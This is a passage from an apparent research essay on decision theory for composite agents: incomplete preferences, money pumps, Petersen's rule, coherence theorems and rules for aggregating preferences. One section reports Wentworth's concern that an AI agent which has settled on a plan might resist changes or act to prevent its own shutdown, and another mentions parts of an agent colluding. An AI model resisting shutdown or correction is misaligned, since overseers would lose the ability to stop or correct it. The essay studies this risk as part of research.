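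The second objection is that resolute choice can conflict with the concern for the worse off that motivated the rule. If Alice gets the offer, the resolute couple accept it, which gives her 17 instead of 10 and Bob 5 instead of 10. They knowingly favour the person who is already better off. One could reply that the priority for the worse off applies only to expectations before the toss. Gustafsson sees no reason to care about those expectations once the couple know how the coin landed.

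How serious this is depends on why the agent uses the geometric ranking. If the ranking represents a bargain, Bob accepted the risk of getting 5 in return for an equal chance of 17. If it is meant to keep any drive from being badly neglected, a neglected drive gains little from having earlier had a chance of doing well.

Applying the logarithm to each outcome before averaging would satisfy the VNM axioms and remove the need for resolve, but the whole could then overrule its parts even in a single choice. Suppose only Alice's utility is at stake, and she can have either a fair coin toss between 17 and 5 or a sure 10. She prefers the toss because its expected utility is 11. The average logarithm is about 2.22 for the toss and 2.30 for the sure 10, so the whole chooses the sure 10.

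### Trading through an unranked option

Under the unanimity rule, the couple cannot rank Atlanta and Boston. Suppose they live in Atlanta and are willing to swap any two options that they cannot rank. They swap Atlanta for Boston, and then Boston for Atlanta minus a penny. Alice prefers Atlanta to Boston even if it means losing a penny, and Bob prefers Boston, so the unanimity rule forbids neither trade. The couple end up back in Atlanta with a penny less.

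The couple did not have to make these trades. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if they never permit it to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. The couple are unexploitable but not opportunistic.

Wentworth's committee, which keeps what it has unless every member approves a change, avoids this loss by refusing the first trade. But it can also miss a gain this way. If the couple could swap Atlanta for Boston and then Boston for Atlanta plus a penny, the committee would again refuse the first trade and never get the penny. David and John had the same problem when they could get pepperoni only by accepting anchovy first, and they solved it by signing a contract.

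Petersen proposes a solution that needs no contract, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. List the plans that are still available. Discard any plan that is worse than another, and any plan that is exactly as good as a discarded one.
2. Discard any remaining plan that the agent ranked below another plan that was available earlier, even if that other plan is no longer available.
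3. Follow any plan that is left.

| What the couple could get in exchange for Boston | Committee that keeps what it has | Petersen's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta minus a penny | Atlanta | Atlanta or Boston |
| Atlanta plus a penny | Atlanta | Boston, or Atlanta plus a penny |

In the first case, once the couple have moved to Boston, they will not accept Atlanta minus a penny, because they had ranked that plan below staying in Atlanta. In the second case, they rule out plain Atlanta at the start because a better version is available.

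Petersen proves that an agent using this rule is opportunistic if it knows which choices lie ahead and has stable preferences with no cycle that includes a strict preference. For a naive agent, but not a sophisticated one, the proof also assumes that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The rule never makes the agent choose an option it currently ranks lower, whereas a resolute couple using the geometric ranking may have to.

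Petersen's rule also helps with the year abroad. After the toss, unanimity does not rank accepting against declining, so the couple could decline whichever offer came. But both ranked the plan to decline either offer below the plan to accept either, so the rule excludes the plan to decline, provided the couple remember what they would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

A difficulty remains when the agent's parts can refuse trades. To get the extra penny, the couple have to move to Boston, and the rule then allows them to stay there. If they stayed, Alice would end up with 1 instead of 2, so she has good reason to veto the first trade unless Bob promises to move back. In the discussion of the post, Petersen notes that the results concern a single agent with incomplete preferences and do not rely on parts. If an agent were built from parts, the parts might collude, which Petersen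 considers the main initial obstacle to that approach.

#### Whether the gaps survive

Petersen argues that an agent that knows what choices lie ahead can avoid losses without gradually filling in its missing preferences. The example is a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along.

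Wentworth objected that the agent has then filled the gaps in its preferences at the start. After choosing a plan, it behaves as though it had a complete ranking. This could defeat Thornley's shutdown proposal, because a system that had settled on a plan might resist attempts to change it.

Petersen replied that a single choice does not reveal a complete ranking. Suppose the couple choose Boston over Atlanta plus a penny, and an observer concludes that they find the two equally good. The observer should then predict that they will always choose Boston plus a penny over Atlanta plus a penny. But the couple still cannot rank those two options and might choose either. Petersen agreed that leaving several plans open is not enough to make a system safe to shut down, and said that other parts of Thornley's proposal would also be needed. The exchange did not settle whether the resulting system would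 refuse to spend resources on preventing anyone from pressing its shutdown button, which was Wentworth's main concern.

If new options can appear unexpectedly, Petersen's rule can force the agent's choice between options it cannot rank. Petersen proves a limit on this for cases where the options divide into groups, and the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. However many choices the agent faces, it always remains free to choose between at least as many options as there are groups.

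Alice and Bob's options do not divide in this way if lotteries are available. They rank two options above Boston: California, and a lottery with a 7/9 chance of Atlanta and a 2/9 chance of California. But they cannot rank those two against each other, so the proof does not cover this case.

### What coherence theorems prove

Many writers on AI safety have claimed, often citing "coherence theorems", that an agent must maximise expected utility or else do worse than it could have by its own standards. Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, argues that none of the theorems they cite establishes this claim. The VNM theorem is about which preferences expected utility can represent, not about losses. The complete class theorem, also a popular citation, does concern strategies that do worse than an available alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

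Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they rely on further assumptions about how the agent behaves. Thornley suggests that an agent with incomplete preferences could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Alice and Bob would then refuse Atlanta minus a penny because they had already turned down Atlanta. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three VNM axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

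*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proves a theorem that involves no trades or adversaries. An agent moves through a series of states, its actions have predictable results, and the agent values only the final state. Under these assumptions, some patterns of behaviour are optimal only if every final state has the same value. For example, if an agent can reach any state at any time but always stays where it is, its behaviour is optimal only if each state is at least as good as all the others, which means they all have the same value.

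The proof works backwards. If A and B are both available at the same point in time, and the agent sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, then both choices can be optimal only if A and B lead to equally good final states. If a chain of such equalities links all the final states, the agent's behaviour can be optimal only if they are all equally good. Otherwise, the behaviour is optimal for some assignment of unequal values to the final states.

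The theorem is correct, but it does not show that agents with incomplete preferences harm themselves. If Alice and Bob always stay in whichever of Atlanta and Boston they already live in, the theorem implies that their behaviour is optimal only if the cities have the same value. Yet both spouses care where they live, and staying put never leaves the couple with an option that they jointly rank below another. Wentworth and Lorell say explicitly that their theorem is about the preferences an agent reveals through its behaviour, so it is compatible with Thornley's claim, which is about whether an agent does badly by its own, possibly incomplete, preferences.

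The theorem also excludes uncertainty, so it does not apply to the couple waiting for a job offer. Wentworth and Lorell call this exclusion its most important limitation, and they expect the theorem's other lessons to extend to more realistic cases. The proof already adapts to agents that are only approximately optimal.

### Does avoiding exploitation require expected utility?

The resolute couple avoid the money pump while violating independence, and an agent using Petersen's rule avoids it while violating completeness. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, adds that nobody has found a money pump against agents who violate continuity. A person violates continuity if, for example, their desire for safety has absolute priority over all their other drives. They will pay a penny to avoid a risk of injury, whether the risk is 10 percent, 1 percent, or one in a trillion. This may be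 unwise, but it is not a sure loss, because each penny reduces a risk they care about.

Bales suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how an agent behaves. But Bales reads Thornley as asking whether the agent will actually decide by maximising expected utility.

Even if an agent is vulnerable to a money pump, removing the vulnerability may not be worth the effort. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can give them cyclic preferences, yet they survive in ruthless competition. To pump an agent, a seller has to know its preferences, want to exploit them and be able to offer the right trades. Such a seller could often use fraud or threats instead, which also work on expected utility maximisers. Bales also notes that calculating expected utility in fine detail is computationally intractable, and that effort put into consistency could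 go into other abilities. An agent might therefore do best to be consistent only where it is most likely to meet an exploiter.

Removing a circle from someone's preferences can itself be costly. Suppose the parts of a person that care about rent, commute and size prefer, by majority vote, flat A to B, B to C, and C to A. The person hires an agent that ranks A above B and B above C. Because the agent's preferences are transitive, it also prefers A to C and will pay to exchange C for A, even though the person prefers C.

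Expected utility can also be too easy to satisfy. Bales describes someone who pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. We can represent this as maximising utility by assigning a high value to having a banana at one time, a carrot at the next and an apple at the last. Any behaviour fits some utility function if we can choose the function afterwards. Wentworth and Lorell accept this, but reply that coherence becomes informative only once we specify what the utility is about, such as the final state.

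*Decision Theory Doesn't Prove That Useful Strong AIs Will Doom Us All* (2026) points out that a utility function can legitimately take into account an agent's actions as well as their results. If Alice and Bob care about keeping their promises to each other, they have a reason to stay in Atlanta that comparing cities would leave out. But they should decide whether they care about keeping promises before they run the tests. Otherwise, they could excuse any failure by adding a new preference.

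### Checklist

The table holds the parts' preferences over outcomes fixed. Only the unanimity rule needs the test for unranked options, because majority voting can at least treat two options as tied, and the remaining rules rank every pair.

| Rule | Avoids a sure loss? | Avoids harm to every part? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed positive weights | Yes | Yes | The parts agree on probabilities, and nobody recalculates the scales between decisions |
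| Weighted sum with scales recalculated for each decision | Not always, because it can choose in a circle | Not always | Fixing the scales in advance turns it into the rule above |
| Nash bargaining or the geometric ranking | Yes, if resolute or sophisticated | Yes, if resolute | Resolute choice requires one plan for all the decisions, a fixed zero for each part, and parts that keep to the plan |
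| Unanimity | Yes, including through unranked options, under Petersen's rule | Yes, under Petersen's rule | The agent foresees its choices and remembers its earlier plans, and no part vetoes a necessary step |
| Value each lottery as the most cautious part does | Yes, if resolute or sophisticated | Yes, if resolute | Resolute choice requires one plan for all the decisions |
| Merge beliefs, then maximise a weighted sum | Yes | No, if the parts agree for opposite reasons, as with the lakeside cottage | The agent merges the beliefs once and then updates them as a single agent would |
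| Critch's rule, with weights that follow the parts' predictions | Yes | Yes, by each part's own initial beliefs | The parts report their beliefs honestly and honour their bets |
| Majority voting | Only if the votes produce no circles | No | Voting once on whole plans can prevent harm to every part, but only if those votes produce no circles |
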